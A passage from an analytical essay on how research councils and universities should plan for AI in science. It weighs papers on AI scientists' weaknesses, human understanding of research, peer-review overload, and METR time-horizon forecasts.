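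Their next complaint is that the models learn from scientific papers, which mostly report what worked and leave out failed attempts. Papers also omit the practical knowledge that experienced researchers never write down, such as which published recipes need adjusting. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failures did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making certain crystals. The experiment shows that the missing records are valuable, but also that AI can learn from them once laboratories share them.

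Bisht and colleagues also worry that a model trained on published papers will reject any result that contradicts them. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory, and won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think an AI model would probably have dismissed the pattern. But many human experts were hostile to it for years, so the example doesn't show that AI would have done worse.

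The third problem is a lack of variety. Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to one another as repeated answers from a single model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the materials hypotheses scored 0.64 across companies and 0.72 within a model.

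Asking more models added little variety. Ten hypotheses about the materials papers contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten. The experiment doesn't show that preference training caused the similarity. It also doesn't compare the models with human scientists, who may have similar ideas to one another after reading the same paper.

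Finally, AI agents are bad at learning from results. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26 per cent of cases. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5 per cent for the "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and memory.

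Bisht and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds won't solve the problem. That seems right, but the same numbers suggest that better models might solve it. The evaluation therefore only weakly supports their broader claim that the problem isn't a matter of scale.

They also point to GNoME, an AI system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other scientists had independently made 736 of them by the time its results came out. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so that figure isn't a success rate. But a later review found that the overwhelming majority of the structures it assessed weren't new, couldn't be made with current technology or had no clear use.

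Bisht and colleagues don't think these weaknesses are permanent. They call autonomous AI scientists "a goal worth pursuing" and suggest how to build them. Laboratories could film their procedures and publish their failures, while developers could train models on scientific simulators and give agents a lasting record of what they believe and how confident they are. The paper is therefore good evidence against handing a laboratory over to AI agents in 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether to do so in 2036.

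### The costs of relying on today's tools

Planning around existing AI has risks too, because today's tools can change science for the worse. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million research papers in which Hao and colleagues compared scientists who used AI with those who didn't. The AI users published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22 per cent fall in their engagement with one another's work.

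AI may help a scientist's career while making science as a whole narrower. Part of the career benefit may not come from AI, since productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools. The narrowing is also small so far. But a university that rewards papers and citations would encourage more of it, because each scientist would gain from using AI even if the field became narrower.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study how this kind of narrowing could do harm. They imagined 100 research teams working on the same problem. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular method, which gives just over a million possible strategies. A strategy's score is the average payoff from its decisions:

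*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) Σ φᵢ(*dᵢ*; *Sᵢ*)

Here *N* is 20, *dᵢ* is one decision, φᵢ is its payoff, and *Sᵢ* is the set of other decisions that affect that payoff. In the main simulations, *Sᵢ* contains nine decisions. A method that works well for one team may therefore work badly for another that has made other decisions differently.

The AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. In each round, a team has a 10 per cent chance of looking at its most successful neighbour and copying that neighbour's strategy if it is better. Otherwise, the team either asks the AI for advice or tries changing one decision in its own area of expertise. The simplest AI advises every team to copy the leading team's choices on those ten decisions. Teams follow the advice only if it improves their score. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no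 AI.

The shared adviser reduced the variety of strategies by 25 per cent on average. Whether this did harm depended on how easily the problem split into two parts, one the AI could advise on and one it couldn't. Each decision's payoff depended on that decision and nine others. When at least eight of these ten were in the same part of the problem, low or moderate use of AI led to better final strategies. With seven or fewer, the AI helped very little at best, and heavy use made the results worse.

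The AI often helped at first, even when it did harm later. Teams quickly copied a good strategy and then stopped looking for a better one. Communities whose teams had expertise in only five decisions kept a small benefit, but those with expertise in 15 often ended up worse off than if they had never used AI. A strong research field may therefore have more to lose than a weak one from a shared adviser, and its early results could be misleadingly good.

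Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two other kinds of AI. One copied a random team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, but this helped only when the problem could easily be split into parts. The other analysed each team's whole strategy and recommended the single change that would improve it most. This personalised AI helped on a much wider range of problems, and light use preserved the variety of strategies or slightly increased it. It helped more when teams concentrated their efforts on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

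The simulation shows how a shared adviser could harm science but doesn't measure how often it does. Its teams know immediately whether advice is good, while real scientists may take years to find out, so bad advice could do more damage in practice. The personalised AI has complete information about what each team is doing and how every change would turn out, which no real system has. The simulation also assumes that everyone uses one AI, but the experiment by Bisht and colleagues suggests that using several would add only a little variety.

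### Which weaknesses will last?

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) warned against assuming that AI will keep improving at its current pace. Progress could speed up, slow down or stop, and the history of AI includes long periods of stagnation and many bad predictions. He also observed that AI hadn't yet produced a discovery that transformed a science, and that its greatest successes had mostly been on specific problems within existing theories.

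This is a good reason not to plan around a single date for AI surpassing human researchers, but also not to assume that AI will stay as it is. A council that expects today's weaknesses to remain in 2034 is making a forecast too. Jedlička himself says some criticisms of AI have become hard to defend, including the strongest versions of the claim that language models only recombine what they have read. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, leading models often scored below 10 per cent in early 2025, and some had passed 40 per cent by June 2026.

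The table sorts the main reasons for planning around existing AI by how long they are likely to hold.

| Reason | Will it last? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments are slow | Mostly | Better planning can reduce the number of experiments, but cells and crystals still take time to grow |
| People should decide what science is for | Yes | This is a question of values as well as ability |
| Science should help people understand the world | Yes | It would remain a goal even if AI made every discovery |
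| AI lacks practical laboratory knowledge | Perhaps for years | Someone has to record it, or robots have to learn it by doing experiments |
| AI doesn't learn from failed experiments | Until laboratories share them | AI has already learned from such records when it had them |
| Models suggest similar ideas | Unclear | Developers could train for variety, but most customers may not ask for it |
| Agents ignore evidence against their beliefs | Probably not | Better underlying models may fix much of this |
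| Tests of AI don't resemble real research | No | This is a weakness of the tests and says little about what AI can do |

Not every lasting reason to plan around current AI supports keeping science as it is. Slow experiments, for example, limit how much AI can speed up research. AlphaFold cut some work from months or years to minutes, but John Jumper, one of its creators, roughly estimates that it has made structural biology only 5 to 10 per cent more efficient. Even an AI that surpassed human researchers could have to wait six months for a result, just as a human scientist would. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to fund laboratories than to keep training the same number of researchers.

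The reasons based on human values don't depend on AI's weaknesses. If people should understand science and decide what it is for, universities should keep training some scientists even if AI becomes better at research. But a research council can't work out from this whether it needs 5,000 new doctoral students a year or 500.

Weaknesses in AI that may be temporary still matter for short-term decisions. A laboratory choosing software for the next two years should care a lot that AI agents ignore contrary evidence. But a university admitting a doctoral student in 2027 shouldn't give that weakness much weight, because the student will probably be looking for a research job in the 2030s.

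How long some of AI's weaknesses last will also depend on what institutions do about them. Publishing failed experiments is an obvious reform for anyone planning around existing AI, because it would help human scientists immediately. It would also give AI some of the knowledge it now lacks, so AI could sooner gain an ability that the plan doesn't account for.

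## The case for reforms that do not depend on the forecast

Publishing failed experiments would help scientists whether or not AI ever surpasses them. Some people want institutions to concentrate on reforms like this, which would be worth making under almost any forecast. Heidari and Mohseni reach this position by asking what science is for, while others point out that journals, conferences and funders already receive more work than they can check.

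### If AI were already better at research

Heidari and Mohseni assume, rather than predict, that AI already does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do. They do this so that their conclusions will still hold as AI improves. They argue that if people should lead research even under that assumption, people should also lead it now.

They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus, and people should use the vaccine. But nobody would know why it worked, or be able to carry on if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding" of the world, in the service of human ends and values. They define these terms carefully:

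- **Understanding** means that people can explain a claim, challenge it, and keep the skills to work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.
- It is **collective** because nobody has to understand everything, as long as human members of the community understand the parts between them.
- It is **durable** only if each generation of researchers passes these abilities on to the next. An archive of correct results isn't enough.
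- **Human ends and values** come in because facts alone can't settle which questions are worth asking.

They give three reasons for this aim. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct mistakes (including AI's), and a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. They accept that the argument about mistakes would be weaker if people could independently confirm that AI was reliable and had good aims. A funder who cared only about cures, and had good grounds to trust AI, might then reject the principle. So although the position doesn't depend on a forecast, it relies on a value that not everyone shares.

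The principle leads to a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions set the goals, while researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

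Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should choose research questions even if a perfect AI knew what they value. They compare this to an election whose result an AI could predict with certainty. Announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting.

The test is fairly permissive about checking work. Researchers who understand their own analysis can let AI search it for errors, and AI can replicate published studies. The test is stricter about interpretation, where a named author has to answer for each conclusion, and about training, where students should do the parts of research that build skills without AI until they are competent.

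### A proof that nobody can explain

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, could easily accept an AI system's proof of a theorem even though no mathematician can say why the theorem is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, many with proofs that Lean can check.

The proof fails the first part of the test because a mathematician could follow every line and still miss the idea that makes it work. Nobody could then adapt the method to another problem or reconstruct the argument without the machine. The proof can pass the second part if an accountable person chose the problem and decides what the result means.

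Heidari and Mohseni would therefore call the theorem verified but not understood. A finding is understood if it is verified and people can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers who report the theorem should state that nobody can explain it, and so should anyone who later relies on it. Funders should pay people to work out the explanation, starting with results that many others depend on or whose failure would do serious harm.

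Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked more cases than any person could by hand. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program, but an AI proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

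The example also shows that the test is ambiguous. Nobody can know in advance whether a proof will be explicable, so a literal reading would forbid mathematicians to ask AI for one. But that would make rules about verified findings unnecessary. Heidari and Mohseni say elsewhere that their framework governs what enters the record as understood, not what people may use. On that reading, mathematicians could ask AI for as many proofs as they liked if they labelled them honestly, which makes the test much less restrictive than it first appears.

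### Does insisting on understanding cost too much?

If AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research could let people die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. A treatment that works in clinical trials could enter the record as verified while researchers look for the explanation.

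This reply works well once the treatment exists, but less well for the research that comes before, because having people choose the methods and interpret the results could delay every step. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining results can't be spent finding new ones. They think the loss is worth accepting, but they don't say how large it would have to be to change their minds.

The proposal includes an exception for urgent needs. Researchers could set the understanding requirement aside if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives approved this democratically, the researchers disclosed that they had done so, and the results got priority for later explanation. People would still have to direct the work.

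The exception would suit a pandemic. Cancer is a harder case because it kills people every year. If cancer research always qualifies, the exception covers much of medicine, and if it doesn't, the original objection still applies. Democratic approval could also take eight months, which would make it useless if AI would have saved only six months, so governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as urgent.

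Another objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists couldn't derive the theory behind their own instruments, and most researchers couldn't do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that specialists and toolmakers usually kept the understanding that other people gave up. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI could also take over the judging.

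The point about judging is the stronger one, because people have lost understanding even without AI. In *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor retell the story of William Thurston, who proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston later thought that few people still understood the subject as well as specialists had at the time, although many interesting questions remained. The story weakens the claim that AI would cause a new kind of loss, but it also makes the loss more plausible, since an AI that answers a field's best questions could drive people away much faster than Thurston did.

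AI might also be very good at explaining its results. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with its help. If an AI system could teach any new proof to a graduate student in a week, few important proofs would remain unexplained for long. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well afterwards and saved no significant time. But this is weak evidence about what an AI that taught better could do.

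### More papers need not mean more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a problem that predates today's AI. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. Scientists in one survey rated Nobel-winning discoveries from earlier and later decades of the twentieth century as about equally important, although the later ones came from a far larger and richer scientific community. Another analysis found that 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. That could mean that scientists are making fewer great discoveries, or only that the discoveries take longer to be recognised.

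Narayanan and Kapoor blame part of the slowdown on the number of papers. When there are too many to read, scientists rely on papers that are already famous, and authors learn that an unusual idea will probably go unnoticed. Universities make this worse by counting papers, because they can't wait decades to see which ones mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

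They also expect AI to add errors. Even before generative AI, they say, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers don't normally check the code behind a paper, and often can't. Researchers who had promised in 1,800 biomedical papers to share their data and code failed to do so for 93 per cent of the papers.

There is fairly strong evidence that science gets less progress from each paper, but weaker evidence that extra papers cause slower progress, because problems may also be getting harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder problems explain at most part of the slowdown within fields, since new tools keep opening up new fields. They also admit that every measure of progress has flaws. For example, one measure of "disruptive" research doesn't count AlphaFold.

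A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay was about the AI of 2025, while the people it criticised were predicting something very different. This is a serious objection to the essay as a forecast, because an AI that could read every paper and pick out the few that matter would relieve the shortage of attention. The objection is much weaker against the reforms, because universities shouldn't reward people for the number of papers they write, whether or not such an AI is built.

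### When judgement is cheap to imitate

Several papers from 2026 explain why AI puts particular strain on institutions that ration expert judgement. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that AI can now imitate competent judgement in text at almost no cost. A reader can't easily tell a careful review from an imitation, so a journal's approval becomes worth less unless somebody has checked the work. A companion paper, *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities*, adds that a community will tolerate only so much unchecked AI judgement before it stops trusting the journals that allow it. This is plausible, but Lovén knows of nobody who systematically measures that limit.

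Like Törnberg, Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the effort of writing a paper used to keep submissions down. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers comparably easier to check. If checking one paper takes *c* hours and *V* papers arrive, reviewers need *c* × *V* hours. Once that exceeds the time they have, they must check less carefully or turn papers away unread.

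Ma doubts that better AI would solve this by itself, because paper mills and careless authors could keep using cheap, unreliable systems even if the best ones stopped making mistakes. Ma's argument that checking is harder to scale up than writing is less convincing, because a journal could run a thousand copies of a good AI checker too, and Lean already checks long proofs with little computing power. The argument is strongest where checking a claim means repeating a physical experiment.

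### The strain on reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and conference figures show the strain most clearly. The table uses figures from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and from *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) by ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology.

| | Submissions | Reviewers |
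|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2025 to 2026 | 11,603 to 19,525 (up 68 per cent) | 18,325 to 21,674 (up 18 per cent) |
| ACL Rolling Review, January to May 2026 | 10,518 to 17,087 (up 62 per cent) | 8,633 to 10,636 (up 23 per cent) |

ACL Rolling Review had almost the same number of qualified area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, in May as in January, but each had about 12 papers to oversee instead of seven. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and made authors with several submissions review more.

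A conference can recruit more reviewers if it tries hard enough. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to AAAI, another large AI conference, roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for 2026, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000. But recruiting that quickly probably brings in less experienced reviewers, so conferences may be short of expertise more than people.

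The next ICLR may be much larger. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to the 2027 conference at 60,000 and shares another user's claim that this is more than in all previous years combined. The conference's own count would be stronger evidence.

AI isn't the only cause. Submissions to NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), and ICLR says that much of its field's growth came before AI could do much research. Review was also already unreliable. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) describes an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them. AI conferences are an extreme case, since their subject is growing fast and their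 authors know the tools best. Other fields may face the same problem later, but this evidence doesn't show that biology or history has it now.

Some of the new errors clearly come from AI. Dougherty and Kiesler cite a study that found about 147,000 made-up citations in papers from 2025. ICLR (2026) used software to look for such citations, but even this simple check took a lot of human work, because the software raised so many false alarms that at least three people had to look at every paper it flagged.

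### Limits on how much people can submit

Several institutions have responded by limiting submissions. NIH (2025) accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after finding that AI tools had let some submit more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a preprint server, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first, as Ma describes. The ICLR conference now limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may lack an author qualified to review for it.

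ICLR had some evidence for the stricter rule. About 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by people on its committee. But the organisers admit that the rule could tempt senior researchers to lend their names to papers they didn't work on.

High caps on submissions stop the worst cases but leave most of the reviewing load in place. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors sent ICLR more than 20 papers in 2026, and NIH says that relatively few researchers will reach its limit. If AI led everyone who now submits two applications a year to NIH to submit four, their total would double without anyone exceeding the limit.

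### Checking what people understand

Rules about how people use AI are hard to enforce. ICML, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers in 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Under the looser policy, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one prohibited use. The true figures could be higher, because some reviewers may not have admitted breaking the rules. Which policy reviewers were assigned to had almost no effect on scores or final decisions.

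Heidari and Mohseni therefore prefer to test whether people can answer for their work without AI. In their exams, doctoral students could analyse data live and criticise papers they hadn't seen before. Heidari discloses that she took the wording of the two-part test in their own paper, with minor changes, from suggestions by Anthropic's model Claude. By their standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can explain and defend the test themselves.

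Nihar Shah, an editor at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tried something similar in August 2026. He invited authors to talk to him about ten papers that were due for rejection without review. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that he held meetings about seven of the papers, and that in three of those meetings the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol in the paper meant. Shah chose papers that already looked weak, so the result is poor evidence about submissions in general. The method would also be hard to scale, since half an hour for each of the 17,087 papers that ACL Rolling Review received in May would take more than 8,500 hours.

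A journal could reserve such conversations for papers that raise suspicion, and some give obvious grounds for it. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists submissions to ICLR 2027 that have blank results or notes telling the authors to replace invented numbers with real ones. He stresses that these notes don't establish that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive. Reviewers should reject results that a paper calls placeholders, whoever wrote them.

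### Who would pay for verification

Checking more work will take money as well as rules. Lovén proposes that journals publish separate certificates for different kinds of check. Readers would then know whether somebody had rerun an analysis or only read about it. Software could confirm that the numbers agree, the citations exist and the code runs, and people would judge whether the result is sound and interesting.

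Certificates are worth little unless someone checks the accuracy of those who issue them. When researchers tested the articles in one journal issue that carried badges for open data, they could fully reproduce only one in 14. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* compares this risk to the one posed by credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. That arrangement produced useful ratings for decades but failed badly with the complex financial products behind the 2008 crisis. Journals that charge authors to publish have a similar conflict of interest. Lovén therefore wants research funders to pay for verification, and to require it only from services that pass regular audits of their own accuracy.

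Ma would make each paper easier to check by asking authors for a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would draw the diagram once, and each reviewer could examine one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype. A careless author could ask AI for a plausible blueprint too, so blueprints would save reviewers time only if false links were easier to spot than false claims in ordinary text.

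Other proposals would reward people who do the checking. Dougherty and Kiesler want universities to count reviewing towards tenure, and want conferences to measure how reliably AI tools perform each task. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to treat time spent mentoring as a legitimate cost of research, and to ask applicants how they will keep control of work they give to AI.

### How independent of the forecast are these reforms?

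The reforms vary in how well they would hold up under different forecasts.

| Reform | If AI stops improving | If AI surpasses human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Live exams without AI | Show which students have learned the skills | Help to keep people able to challenge AI's results |
| Paid checks of data, code and experiments | Catch errors that reviewers miss now | Become more useful as results multiply |
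| Labels for verified and understood findings | Matter in a few fields, such as mathematics | Show how far each field depends on AI |
| Limits on submissions | Protect reviewers' time | Could keep out good results as well as bad ones |
| Promotion based on work that is hard to automate | Works if committees know what AI can't do | Leaves little or nothing to reward |

The last proposal, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that universities might count only papers that are hard to automate, such as those proposing new theories. Unlike the other reforms, this one depends on a forecast, because a university would have to guess what AI will be unable to do by the time its new staff come up for promotion.

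Exams, disclosure and paid checks are safer choices, but a funder still has to decide how much of each to buy. Suppose AI produces *n* important results a year that nobody understands, and explaining each one takes a person *t* years. Keeping up would take *n* × *t* people. With 1,000 results and half a year for each, a country would need 500 people. With 100,000 results, it would need 50,000, or about 4,000 if AI taught so well that each explanation took only two weeks. Heidari and Mohseni give a reason to train some of these people, but a funder would need a forecast of AI to estimate how many.

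A funder may be sure that science needs more replication and still not know whether to build two new laboratories or 20. If the laboratories will open in 2032, the right number depends on how many results will need testing by then and how much of that work AI will be able to do without a laboratory.

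## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Anyone using AI forecasts to plan science will probably come across a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing AI models completing longer and longer tasks. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI rapidly overtaking people, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The graph is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software, but much weaker evidence about when AI will surpass human researchers.

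### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *p* is the chance that the AI completes it, and β measures how quickly the AI's success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half. The horizon is much shorter if the AI has to succeed more reliably. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours.

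A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

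METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recent growth has been faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures also depend on the choice of tasks, and an older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, rather than 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

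By May 2026 the best models were doing so well that METR couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, though press reports, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), describe the tasks as taking a working week.

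### Extending the trend

If the trend continues, AI models will complete half of METR's month-long tasks by September 2027 and half of its year-long tasks by autumn 2028. A working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months.

The 27-hour figure could be quite wrong without changing those dates much. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by a little over four months.

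The horizon on real work seems to be much shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research, about a ninth of METR's figure. The table shows when each horizon would reach a working year, using METR's latest doubling time and its average since 2019.

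| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, on METR's new tasks | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| About 3 hours, on OpenAI's own research | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |

Even a ninefold difference in today's horizon moves the date by only about a year at the faster rate. The doubling rate matters much more. If the three-hour horizon doubled once a year, it wouldn't reach a working year until 2036.

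Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work is much slower. He compared horizons at 80 per cent success, and the estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations from METR's graph.

Those few months are a short period for estimating a growth rate. Naam also inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of AI ability, which may not be the best guide. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible as written. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could not score above 80 per cent. But OpenAI and Google are measuring work that their staff want done, so a funder should give their figures a lot of weight.

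Progress could also speed up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

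Small changes in the doubling time would add up. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year in about 17 months instead of 22. If each took 10 per cent more, the same growth would take about 29 months. The accelerating curve also implies infinitely many doublings within three years, which is a good reason not to extend any of these curves very far.

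### Long tasks and research ability

A model that could complete half of METR's year-long tasks still might not be able to do a year of a scientist's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers. The people METR timed were new to each task, unlike a researcher who has spent years on a problem. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

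The latest tests included some work that needs judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are getting better at this work too, moving from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can calculate a date for them as they can for software.

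Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar divide when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on those subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which makes it much easier to train a model by rewarding correct ones.

The graph's units can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult 26 AI models find them. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. So going from three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth before 2025 look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours since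 then.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. If he is right, nobody can tell from a curve alone whether AI is improving at a constant rate. People can still ask when AI will pass a particular test, but not how far a given number of doublings would take it towards being a scientist.

Long projects may also be easier for AI than the graph suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people rarely do a year-long project as a single task. They divide it into pieces that take days or weeks, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. She suggests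 that a mathematician's struggle with one hard conjecture might be a real year-long task. Research probably contains more problems like that than commercial software does, but nobody knows how many.

### What experts expect

Experts can take account of things that a trend leaves out, such as judgement and laboratory work, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 2047 date mentioned earlier comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116.

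Many of the researchers probably hadn't thought about either question for long, and picturing a particular job may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues also found that people's answers implied later dates when they were asked how likely something was to happen by a certain year than when they were asked in which year it would reach a certain probability. A research council could therefore shift its forecast by decades just by rewording a question.

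The answers have also changed quickly. A similar survey a year earlier put the two dates at 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years closer. Thirteen years is almost as long as an American university needs to change its permanent staff.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a question closer to what science planners need to know. The first results, published in late 2025, came from more than 300 experts in AI, economics and policy. The scenarios for 2030 included rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer, and slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The experts estimated what share of the panel would eventually judge each scenario closest to what had happened. Their average estimates were 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow progress.

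The 23 per cent isn't quite the probability that AI will transform research by 2030, because the rapid scenario also includes AI writing prize-worthy novels. Someone who expects great science from AI but poor fiction might hesitate to choose that scenario. The panel also answered before the advances of 2026. Still, a funder could reasonably conclude from the forecasts that informed people disagree a great deal, and that many of them thought a transformation within five years was a serious possibility.

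### What companies have promised

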